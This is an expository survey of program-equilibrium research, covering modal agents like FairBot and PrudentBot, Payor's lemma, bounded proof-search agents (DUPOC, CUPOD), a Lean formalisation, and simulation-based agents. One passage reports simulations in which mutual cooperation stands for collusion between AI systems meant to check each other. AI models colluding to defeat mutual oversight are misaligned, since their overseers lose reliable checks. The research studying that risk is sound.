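JustBot cooperates with an agent if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same rule, so the two make the same move against every opponent. But an opponent that reads source text can treat them differently. A program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates, and so collects 5 points. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. A ranking based only on modal opponents would therefore put JustBot level with FairBot,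 even though a very simple program exploits JustBot.

Any good agent must also look beyond its own match. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof takes three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA can also prove that such a proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with the agent.
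2. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent too.
3. A rank-0 agent's formula depends only on what is provable about the opponent's move against it. FairBot's move and CooperateBot's move are both provably cooperation, so the formula gives the same result for each.

FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the other agent will cooperate, so the theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot. An agent that cooperates with FairBot and exploits CooperateBot needs some test like PrudentBot's, which checks how the other agent plays against DefectBot.

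The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that uses a weak proof system and a strong one. It defects if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if only the strong system proves it, and otherwise defects. This design assumes that CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove and a serious opponent's is harder. With PA and PA+1 as the two systems, the truth values of the agent's cooperation with itself are false, true, true and so on, so it cooperates. But a comment shows that it and FairBot defect against each other, as the rank-0 theorem requires. FairBot cooperates only when a proof exists, and PA can check that proof, so PA can prove FairBot's cooperation whenever it occurs, without the stronger system. The post also suggests using one system with a short and a long limit on proof length. The theorem doesn't cover that variant, which would need results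 like those Critch (2016) proved for bounded agents.

### Other games and the cost of modelling

In a game with more than two actions, a modal agent needs a formula for each action, and exactly one of them must be true at a time. The evaluator's steps still work, but good outcomes are harder to guarantee.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents on one side, some modal agent on the other side beats them all. At each world, this agent plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the previous world, and it stops adapting after a fixed number of worlds. Every modal agent's move eventually settles, so if that number is large enough, the agent beats the whole set.

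The game between modal agents therefore provably has no Nash equilibrium, even if players choose their agents at random. There are only countably many modal agents, so some finite set contains nearly all of the probability, and the other player can choose an agent that beats every agent in that set. Each player can respond to the other's strategy by winning with a probability as close to 1 as they like, but both cannot do this at once. The obvious fix is to let the agents themselves randomise their moves.

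With three players, coalitions can make agreements unstable. Barasz and colleagues give the example of dividing a fixed prize that everyone loses unless a majority agrees on the split. Whatever the split, some pair could do better by agreeing on another one, even if the players can read each other's source code. In games with several good outcomes, agents modelled on FairBot can also face a bargaining problem over which outcome to prove.

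Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation looks less secure if reasoning lowers an agent's score. If each agent loses 0.06 points for every level of nested boxes it uses, CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses 0.06 and PrudentBot loses 0.12. Two FairBots are then no longer in equilibrium, because either player could switch to CooperateBot and still get 3 points without the deduction. But DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, and a pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium.

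There is a better equilibrium in which each player picks CooperateBot with probability 3%, FairBot with 95% and PrudentBot with 2%. Against this mix the agents score as follows:

| Agent | Average points before the fee | Fee | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 |
| FairBot | 3.00 | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| PrudentBot | 3.06 | 0.12 | 2.94 |
| DefectBot | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

The players do as well as two FairBots would. PrudentBot earns back its extra fee by exploiting CooperateBot, which also stops CooperateBot from taking over. No other modal agent does better against the mix. To do so, it would have to exploit CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot using only one level of boxes. An agent with one level cannot yet distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot at world 1, and its move against CooperateBot never changes after that.

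The results above are proved, but those for a changing population come from simulation. In a simulation with slightly different payoffs, where successful agents multiplied, the population cycled instead of settling at the mixed equilibrium, and FairBots were in the majority most of the time. CooperateBots slowly spread, PrudentBots grew by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. When the fee was small, DefectBots stayed rare from almost every starting point. Nobody has proved that this holds in general.

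### Agents based on Payor's lemma

Some newer proposals replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma, which states that if a system proves □(□A → A) → A, then it proves A. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* gives a short proof:

1. A → (□A → A) is a tautology.
2. It is therefore provable, which gives □A → □(□A → A).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □A → A.
4. Step 3 is now a theorem, so □(□A → A) is one too.
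5. By the assumption again, A follows.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Andrew Critch, 2023) uses the lemma to prove that three agents cooperate. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that everyone cooperates if everyone's cooperation is provable. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with 18 in one that first proves Löb's theorem.

The shorter proof doesn't make modal agents cooperate in more cases. In GL, □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, so if the three agents use the same proof system, an evaluator would return the same moves for them as for agents that require a proof that everyone cooperates. Payor's lemma may matter more outside GL, because Löb's theorem fails in some theories where agents assign probabilities to statements about their own beliefs. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* describes a hope that the lemma could lead to cooperation under such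 uncertainty.

Attempts to build a better PrudentBot in this style have run into the same problem at world 0. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the post's author proposed an agent that cooperates if two statements are provable: if the agent's cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates, and if the agent's defection is provable, the opponent defects. This avoids testing the opponent against DefectBot. But at world 0 the agent's defection is provable and FairBot cooperates anyway, so the second statement is not provable from world 1 on. The agent's match with FairBot has the same rows as PA-only PrudentBot's, and both players defect. The post's author later worked through FairBot's match with DefectBot, found the missing consistency assumption and called the problem apparently fatal.

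Another commenter proposed SharkBot, which uses a possibility operator. ◇A means that PA does not disprove A, and it is true at a world if A is true at some lower world. With P for SharkBot's cooperation and Q for its opponent's, the description of SharkBot amounts to:

P ↔ □(□P → Q) ∧ ◇(□¬P → ¬Q)

Under this formula, SharkBot, which was meant to exploit other agents, ends up cooperating with FairBot while FairBot defects. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every possibility statement is false there and SharkBot defects. FairBot therefore defects from world 1 on. SharkBot also defects in world 1 but cooperates from world 2 on. The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with FairBot and itself, but running the match through an evaluator would have immediately shown that FairBot defects.

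### Has the framework been superseded?

In a comment at the end of Arbital's article on modal combat, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that the evidence points away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" for these agents. The institute had hosted the workshop where the original project began. The researcher had moved to logical inductors because they allow more than provability logic does, but still saw modal combat as a way to illustrate a few basic ideas in decision theory.

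Barasz and colleagues had already offered a partial reply to the worry about optimality. They expect agents whose moves ignore predictions, like CooperateBot, and agents that respond sensibly to predictions, like FairBot, to be much more common than TrollBot or JustBot. PrudentBot may be good enough for such a population, though they could not state this formally. Their expectation seems reasonable for TrollBot, which was designed only to make a point, but less convincing for WaitFairBot, because a program can be hard to predict without being designed for a strange purpose.

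*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* expresses continued hope about provability but abandons writing modal formulas directly. It proposes starting with a two-part algorithm. One part searches for proofs about what would follow from each action, and the other chooses an action based on the first report it receives. Modal logic would then be used to describe what the algorithm does.

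## Can an agent that searches for proofs about its opponent be run on a real computer?

The evaluator works out what ideal agents would do without searching for proofs. An agent that plays its own match has to search, and it needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers so that it eventually stops and moves. Barasz and colleagues assumed that such a limit would do little harm, since versions of their key theorems hold when it is high enough. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) found it unclear whether existing results in logic could establish bounded versions of every modal agent, though they called the idea highly promising. Their doubt now looks justified, because bounded FairBots provably cooperate with each other but nobody knows whether bounded PrudentBots do. No one appears to have run either match by searching for proofs.

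### Agents with a length limit

Critch and colleagues study two agents that are mirror images of each other:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's source:
    go through all strings of up to k characters, looking for
        a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if one turns up, cooperate
    otherwise, defect

CUPOD(k), given the opponent's source:
    go through all strings of up to k characters, looking for
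        a proof that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if one turns up, defect
    otherwise, cooperate
```

DUPOC stands for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" and is FairBot limited to proofs of at most *k* characters. CUPOD stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". The proofs are written in a formal system such as PA or an extension of it, and everything the system proves is assumed to be true.

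The limit on proof length can change an agent's move. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds such a proof and defects.

Because the proofs are reliable, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, and CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates. For all sufficiently large *k*, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect, even though these guarantees make CUPOD look more cooperative.

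Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had considered what two FairBots would do against each other, and that all of them, including Critch, got it wrong at first. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues later asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what DUPOC would do against a copy of itself. After five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and DUPOC would defect. These are speakers' informal counts rather than controlled experiments, but the mistake is consistent. People reason that DUPOC would have to prove that its copy proves that DUPOC proves something, and so on, and that no finite proof could contain the whole chain.

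### A version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

No proof has to contain that chain. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, called the parametric bounded Löb theorem. It concerns a formula p[k] that makes a claim about each number *k*, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". Suppose that, for all *k* above some number, the system proves

□<sub>f(k)</sub> p[k] → p[k]

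which means that if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k] is true. The theorem states that the system then proves p[k] itself for every *k* above some threshold.

The function *f* must be increasing and computable, and it must grow fast enough compared with the logarithm of *k*, because a proof about DUPOC(k) has to include *k*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *k* digits to write in binary. A limit of a trillion characters takes only 40 binary digits to state, which leaves plenty of room for the rest of the proof.

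In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem also places four conditions on the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number *k* in a number of characters proportional to log *k*.
- Its proofs can introduce abbreviations and expand them later.
- For any proof, there is a second proof that checks the first one and confirms that it is valid, and the second is longer by at most a constant factor.

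For two DUPOCs with the same limit, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let p[k] be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)".
2. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most *k* characters. DUPOC(k) tries every string up to that length, so it finds the proof and cooperates, which makes p[k] true.
3. Step 2 relies only on DUPOC's code, and the system is strong enough to prove it for all *k* at once. This gives □<sub>k</sub> p[k] → p[k].
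4. By the bounded Löb theorem, the system proves p[k] for every *k* above some threshold.
5. Whatever the system proves is true, so both agents cooperate.

For CUPOD, p[k] becomes "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". The prediction is again self-fulfilling, and as with the unbounded agents, the default move does not determine the outcome.

The proof of the theorem replaces the endless chain with one sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a short enough proof, the agents cooperate." A proof of that sentence would yield a proof of cooperation, which the agents would find, and they would then cooperate. The sentence is therefore true, and this reasoning proves it, so the agents cooperate.

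The two agents can have different source code and different limits. Critch proves that any two agents cooperate if their limits are large enough and each cooperates whenever a sufficiently short proof shows that the other will. The permitted length of this proof grows with the length of the opponent's source code. The argument also works for agents that act randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.9, the probability that two such agents both cooperate is at least 0.8.

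An agent can also search for a proof of a conditional statement. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two CIMCICs play each other, adding a few lines to any proof that both cooperate turns it into a proof of this statement. Setting f(k) to *k*/2 leaves half of the limit for those lines, and the theorem then shows that two CIMCICs cooperate when *k* is large. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason.

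CIMCIC also avoids the problem that makes DIMCID defect against everyone. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the if-then statement, because the first half of that statement would be false. CIMCIC would then cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof can exist.

### What the search costs

These theorems show that a proof exists, but the agent still has to find it. The search code published by Critch and colleagues tries every string of Python's 100 printable characters, shortest first. There are 10<sup>20</sup> strings of ten characters, so a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Each additional character multiplies the time by 100, and a formal proof about two programs is much longer than ten characters.

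The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, however. If the first string that both agents try is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they finish "in a tiny fraction of a second". Checking the proof therefore takes little computation, and nearly all the computation in an ordinary search goes into finding it. Here the programmer has supplied the proof, so the fast run doesn't show that an agent could find it. Someone would also have to write that proof out in full, in the formal language, for these exact programs. Critch and colleagues accept that the details would vary with each agent's implementation. They expect real agents to need heuristic search, the kind of guided search that proof assistants already use.

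Searching in a better order helps only if there is a proof to find. DUPOC defects against DefectBot only after it has gone through every string up to its limit, which is about 10<sup>2000</sup> strings when *k* = 1,000. A practical agent would have to give up sooner, but step 2 of the argument above assumes that DUPOC will find a proof if one exists within its limit. If an agent skips some strings, the argument applies to it only if the proof system can show that the agent would still find the proof it needs.

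Nobody knows how large *k* has to be, either. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians a more general question about Löb's theorem, which is how long the shortest proof of its conclusion can be if its assumption has a proof of *k* symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine suggests starting by programming a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

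Critch and colleagues hoped to change the Haskell evaluator to report the proof length that each agent needs in a match. This would first require a version of GL that tracks proof lengths.

### Has anyone run DUPOC against itself?

Among their open problems, Critch and colleagues ask for an implementation of DUPOC with heuristic proof search, written in a proof assistant such as HOL or Coq, that halts and cooperates with itself on an ordinary computer. They conjecture that this is possible, and also ask how much the two agents' implementations could differ before cooperation fails.

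The problem appears to be still open. In October 2022, someone on a question-and-answer site for users of proof assistants asked how to approach it in Coq, under the title *How can we formalize a game where each player is a program* (2022). The replies describe several obstacles:

- The agents have to handle programs and proofs as data. A programmer would therefore define a small language for agents and proofs inside Coq instead of using Coq's own functions and proofs directly.
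- Coq accepts only functions that always terminate, and programs that analyse each other can easily run forever.
- In Lean, most of the automated proof search lies outside the part of the language about which Lean can prove things, so someone would have to rewrite it.

One reply sketched a solution in Lean but left the proof checker as a placeholder. Its most advanced agent tried only one very simple proof, which would be enough to recognise an opponent that plainly always cooperates. A commenter proposed reducing the computation by having a cooperative program supply a proof that it cooperates, so that its opponent only has to check the proof.

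By November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues had worked on several other problems on the same list but not this one, since they prove what their agents do without running them.

### Löb's theorem in proof assistants

Formal proofs about these agents began with Löb's theorem itself. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, formalised it in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant where every proposition is a type and every proof is a program of that type. In this setting, "A is provable" is the type of source code for programs that prove A. They gave three versions, each of which assumes less than the one before:

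- The first adds Löb's theorem to a tiny language as a basic rule, and shows in 12 lines that this causes no contradiction.
- The second assumes only that the language has quines, and derives the theorem in about a hundred lines.
- The third assumes only an operation that turns a piece of code into a quotation of it, as `%r` does in the Python quine.

Gross and colleagues also wrote CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot in Agda. Each agent receives its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that is true exactly when the agent cooperates. FairBot returns the proposition that its opponent provably cooperates with it. The agent has no move to play until someone determines whether its proposition is true. They mention bounded proof search and possible worlds as ways to make an agent executable, but leave that work out of their paper. Their agents have no limit on proof length,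 so the formalisation gives no information about *k*.

In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) looked for an easier way to prove Löb's theorem in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The usual proof needs two principles that are built into the provability logic GL: the rule that gives □A ("A is provable") from A, and the axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The system also has to prove □A → □□A, which means that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

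Bailitis and colleagues tried an axiom that simplifies the proofs of several related theorems, including Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The axiom was too weak for Löb's theorem because it guarantees which statements are provable, but not what the system can prove about its own proofs. They mechanised the two principles from GL using a more detailed definition of provability.

The remaining step, □A → □□A, takes the most work to prove when proofs have a length limit. A bounded version of it accounts for 96,000 lines, well over half of the Lean code that Duclaux and colleagues produced.

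### The Lean formalisation

An earlier version of the Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covers nine programs and the 45 pairings among them, including each program against itself. People proved the outcome of each pairing, and Lean checked the proofs. The project then added an AI pipeline that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and produces theorems about its matches. The pipeline found new proofs for 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own.

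Duclaux and colleagues expanded the library to twelve programs and 78 pairings. Some search for proofs, others simulate their opponents, and two each play a fixed move. Some of the outcome theorems hold for every *k*, and the others hold only above an unknown threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also mention a separate Lean library by Berns that covers the original modal agents, without limits on proof length.

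Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets certain conditions. Duclaux and colleagues chose one system and dealt with each condition in turn. Their system is PA with two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which.

| Condition on the proof system | In the Lean version |
|---|---|
| It can express every computable function | True, because the system includes PA |
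| It can write *k* in about log *k* characters | True, because the system uses binary numerals |
| Its proofs can use abbreviations | Not needed |
| Checking a proof takes a proof longer by at most a constant factor | A weaker, proven bound takes its place: a polynomial of degree 16 |

The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length grows like a power of log *k*. Even the 16th power of such a length eventually becomes small compared with *k*, but *k* may have to be very large. If a proof had log<sub>2</sub> *k* symbols and checking it took the 16th power of that number, the result would fit within the limit only once *k* passed about 10<sup>32</sup>. The true threshold may be far lower, since 16 is only an upper bound on the degree. Lean has now verified that two DUPOCs cooperate, but the theorem gives no limit that a programmer could use.

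The formalisation also settled the match between DUPOC and CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They couldn't prove this by symmetry, because exchanging C and D in the two programs leaves the letters unchanged inside the proof checker. The system with two action symbols removes this obstacle. If someone exchanges the symbols throughout a proof, the result is another valid proof of exactly the same length. The argument then takes four steps:

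1. DUPOC looks for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC".
2. Exchanging the actions turns each program into the other, so this statement becomes "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect although DUPOC had proved that it cooperates. This is impossible in a sound system.
4. Both searches fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the value of *k*.

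Strictly, this settles the question only for their system. In a system that writes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, swapping the actions would not turn one proof into another, so the argument would fail even if the outcome stayed the same.

### Proving that a search failed

The Lean library decides 69 of the 78 pairings. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic, which comes up when one agent has to prove that another agent's search failed.

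One of these nine pairs DUPOC with CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires a proof of at most *k* symbols that a search with the same limit *k* found nothing.

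Such proofs don't always exist. For example, a program might look for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It can't find a proof, because it would then cooperate, making the proven statement false. The program therefore defects, but there is no proof of this within the limit.

The outcome between DUPOC and CupodTrollBot depends on how many symbols PA needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians have shown that PA needs at least some fixed power of *n*, but they don't know whether about *n* symbols are enough. If DUPOC finds its proof, about *n* symbols are enough, and both agents cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and exploits CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that searches of this kind fail, and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

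PrudentBot has the same problem. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that uses the limit *k* for both its test of the opponent's cooperation and its test against DefectBot. It exploits CooperateBot as intended, but it cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself only if short proofs of failed searches exist. Otherwise, both players defect.

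The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this by using PA+1 for its second test. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a bounded agent can't switch to a stronger system and can only raise its limit. A higher limit for the second test would let PrudentBot find the proof, but its opponent would then have to verify, within its own limit, that this longer search had succeeded. The evaluator's result that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate therefore doesn't automatically apply to programs with limits.

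Duclaux and colleagues also used the proven outcomes to simulate populations of eight programs, in which programs with higher scores became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. When they assumed that the undecided searches succeed, 959 populations ended in full cooperation. The simulations took the outcomes from a table, so no agent searched for a proof while they ran. They also deducted nothing from an agent's score for searching, although even a small deduction is enough to stop a pair of unbounded FairBots from being an equilibrium.

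In another experiment, the programs received only partial information about which opponent they faced. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating and a signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

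### Do AI-written proofs change the cost?

Duclaux and colleagues finished their Lean library in about two months, with AI models writing most of the code. A search guided by such a model should find a proof of cooperation far sooner than one that tries strings in alphabetical order. This makes it more plausible that DUPOC could run on an ordinary computer, as Critch and colleagues conjectured.

However, the theorems in the Lean library show only that a proof of at most *k* symbols exists in the agents' own system, often without constructing it, while DUPOC has to find the proof itself. A DUPOC that accepts proofs in Lean, as the 2022 sketch proposed, might be easier to build, because AI models already write Lean proofs and could draw on existing libraries.

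Using an AI model for the search would also change the agent. The argument for cooperation requires a proof that DUPOC will find any short enough proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove this about a language model. The designers could instead use a model to find the proof in advance and attach it to their programs, as the commenter suggested. They would run the search once for each pair of programs, and the match itself would take a fraction of a second. But this would mostly avoid the open problem rather than solve it, since the agents would no longer search for proofs themselves.

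A better search also doesn't help DUPOC decide when to give up. DUPOC could simultaneously search for a proof that its opponent defects and stop when it found one, which would end the search quickly against DefectBot. But to show that two such agents cooperate, the argument above would also have to rule out either agent finding a proof of defection first. This again requires a short proof that the system contains no short contradiction, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

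## What happens when the agents simulate each other or are written by language models?

An agent that can read its opponent's source code can run that code instead of searching for proofs about it. The obvious program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. But two copies of it never finish running, because each has to finish simulating the other before it can choose a move.

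### A simulation that ends

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop with an occasional unconditional move:

```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the opponent's source:
    with probability ε, cooperate
    otherwise, run the opponent against ε-grounded FairBot
        and make the same move
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each call has a 5% chance of ending the chain and otherwise runs the other player's program, so a chain has 20 calls on average. About 0.6% of chains are longer than 100 calls. The last call returns "cooperate", the call before it copies that move, and so on back to the first call. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however long their chains are.

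Against DefectBot, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating and being exploited. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DefectBot gets 1.2 points on average. Its owner would have got 3 by submitting a program that cooperates, so switching to DefectBot lowers the owner's average score.

If ε is too large, a player can gain by switching to another program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives 2/3 as the highest ε at which two of these programs are in equilibrium, but in its game a player gets only 4 points for exploiting a cooperator. With 5 points, the limit falls to 1/3. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that defects at random one time in six gets slightly more than 3 points on average.

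The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into similar programs, as long as the strategy reacts only to the opponent's last move. The resulting program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how much an opponent can gain by exploiting it.

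### Why a second simulation causes trouble

Many strategies need more than one simulation. For example, an agent may simulate both opponents in a three-player game, or its own previous move as well as its opponent's in a two-player game.

Suppose each call ends at once with probability ε and otherwise runs two more agents of the same kind. Each call then leads to 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. With ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, so the tenth generation of simulations has about 600 calls on average. If the expected total number of calls *N* is finite, it must satisfy *N* = 1 + 2(1 − ε)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/(2ε − 1). This is positive only when ε is above one half, so at one half or below, the expected total is infinite.

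| ε | Average calls, one simulation per call | Average calls, two simulations per call | Chance that the process with two simulations ever ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | infinite | 5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | infinite | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | infinite | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 5 | 100% |

When ε is exactly one half, the process always ends, but very long runs are common enough to make the average length infinite. Raising ε to 0.6 keeps the average low, but the agent then cooperates with DefectBot 60% of the time.

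An agent can safely add simulations that end on their own, such as a trial match between its opponent and DefectBot. A simulated version of PrudentBot could use this trial. Like ε-grounded FairBot, it first cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs the trial and defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. If the opponent defects in the trial, the agent simulates the opponent's move against the agent itself and copies it. With ε = 0.05 and a single trial, it would cooperate with a copy of itself only 51% of the time, because the copy sometimes cooperates with DefectBot by chance and a long chain of simulations can include many trials. If the agent instead runs five trials and defects only when its opponent cooperates in all of them, it cooperates with its copy more than 99.99% of the time and still exploits CooperateBot in 95% of matches.

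Oesterheld doubts that it is always wise to exploit CooperateBot, a program that cooperates unconditionally. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with Filan, he described a player who chooses at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that exploits CooperateBot loses the other program's cooperation. Oesterheld accepted, though, that in a real tournament a CooperateBot is more likely to come from a careless programmer than from a clever scheme.

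### Sharing the random numbers

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves the problem of simulations multiplying by giving every program the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the sequence starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the count is three. The program then simulates all the players, including itself, on the sequence without its first three numbers, then without its first two, then without its first. These simulations correspond to the first three rounds of a repeated game, and the program's actual move to the fourth. Every simulation ends at the same number, 0.02.

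Simulations still run further simulations, so the expected run time remains infinite for small ε. But most of the work is duplicated, since each round needs only one result per player. If the programs store these results, the expected run time becomes finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε. With three players and ε = 0.05, about 57 stored results are enough on average.

If they share random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force on them. This is essentially the range that Tennenholtz reached by comparing program texts. Without shared random numbers, the programs can't sustain some of those outcomes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get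 nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, so two pirates could deter the third from defecting by threatening to hire lawyers.

But suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two simulates it with separate random numbers and notices a defection at most 3/4 of the time, so they both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases. Whatever punishment they choose, the first pirate gets at least 10.66 pieces on average, which is better than cooperating.

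The paper proves that, without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs of any design cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's range. Exactly which outcomes they can reach is still open. Filan worried that players would have to agree on a source of random numbers and on how to use it. Oesterheld replied that the programs still halt if their values of ε differ, but the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

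### Simulation or proof?

Filan objected that ε-grounded FairBot wastes time. Two agents that cooperate by Löb's theorem need one proof, whereas the simulating agents simulate each other in longer chains as ε gets smaller. Reducing the chance of exploitation tenfold makes the chains ten times as long. Oesterheld mostly agreed but suggested that a compiler could recognise two such programs and draw the length of the chain at random instead of running it.

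The main argument for simulation is that an agent can simulate its opponent without understanding it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that a program can run a large neural network without interpreting it, while proving anything about the network's output may be difficult or impossible. Filan defended the work on proofs as a model of agents that have good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs are proofs.

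On real computers, simulation takes far less computation than proof search. Even with ε = 0.001, two simulating agents need only about 1,000 calls on average. DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, must exhaust its proof search before it defects against DefectBot, whereas a simulating agent needs at most one call to DefectBot. But DUPOC is never exploited, while ε-grounded FairBot always has some risk of being exploited.

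The two kinds of agent also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves this for DUPOC without a length limit:

1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, then so does ε-grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying.
3. So if it is provable that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable, and both agents cooperate.

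PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore modifies PrudentBot slightly, so that it accepts a proof that this probability is at least some threshold. With ε = 0.05, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other if the threshold is 95% or lower. If the threshold is higher, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 5% of the time.

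These results are proofs about ideal agents, and running such a match would still take a lot of computation. ε-grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC's entire proof search to find out what DUPOC does, so simulation saves almost no computation against an opponent that relies on proof.

### An attempt to avoid nested simulation

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an attempt to replace nested simulation with a test for "nice" agents, defined as those that don't exploit an opponent they expect to cooperate. An agent would cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others.

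The first version ran the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. An exploiter can beat this test by detecting programs that ignore their opponents, such as CooperateBot, and cooperating with them while defecting against the agent that ran the test.

The second version edited the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of the testing agent with the answer "cooperate", and then checked whether the edited program could still defect. This works for ε-grounded FairBot. But two copies of the testing agent inspect each other's code without running simulations, so the edit changes nothing, the test is inconclusive, and both defect.

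Time limits cause another problem. BudgetBot simulates its opponent for one second, copies the result if it gets one and otherwise defects. The test correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice, so the testing agent cooperates. But if the test takes more than a second to simulate, BudgetBot runs out of time and defects. A commenter suggested giving each program a budget of computation steps that it could share with its simulations. This would make the limits explicit, but an agent could still run out of steps before reaching an answer.

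### Tournaments between people's programs

Time limits also mattered in a tournament that LessWrong users held in 2013. They submitted 21 programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to choose a move. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, with 39 points, was biased towards defection.

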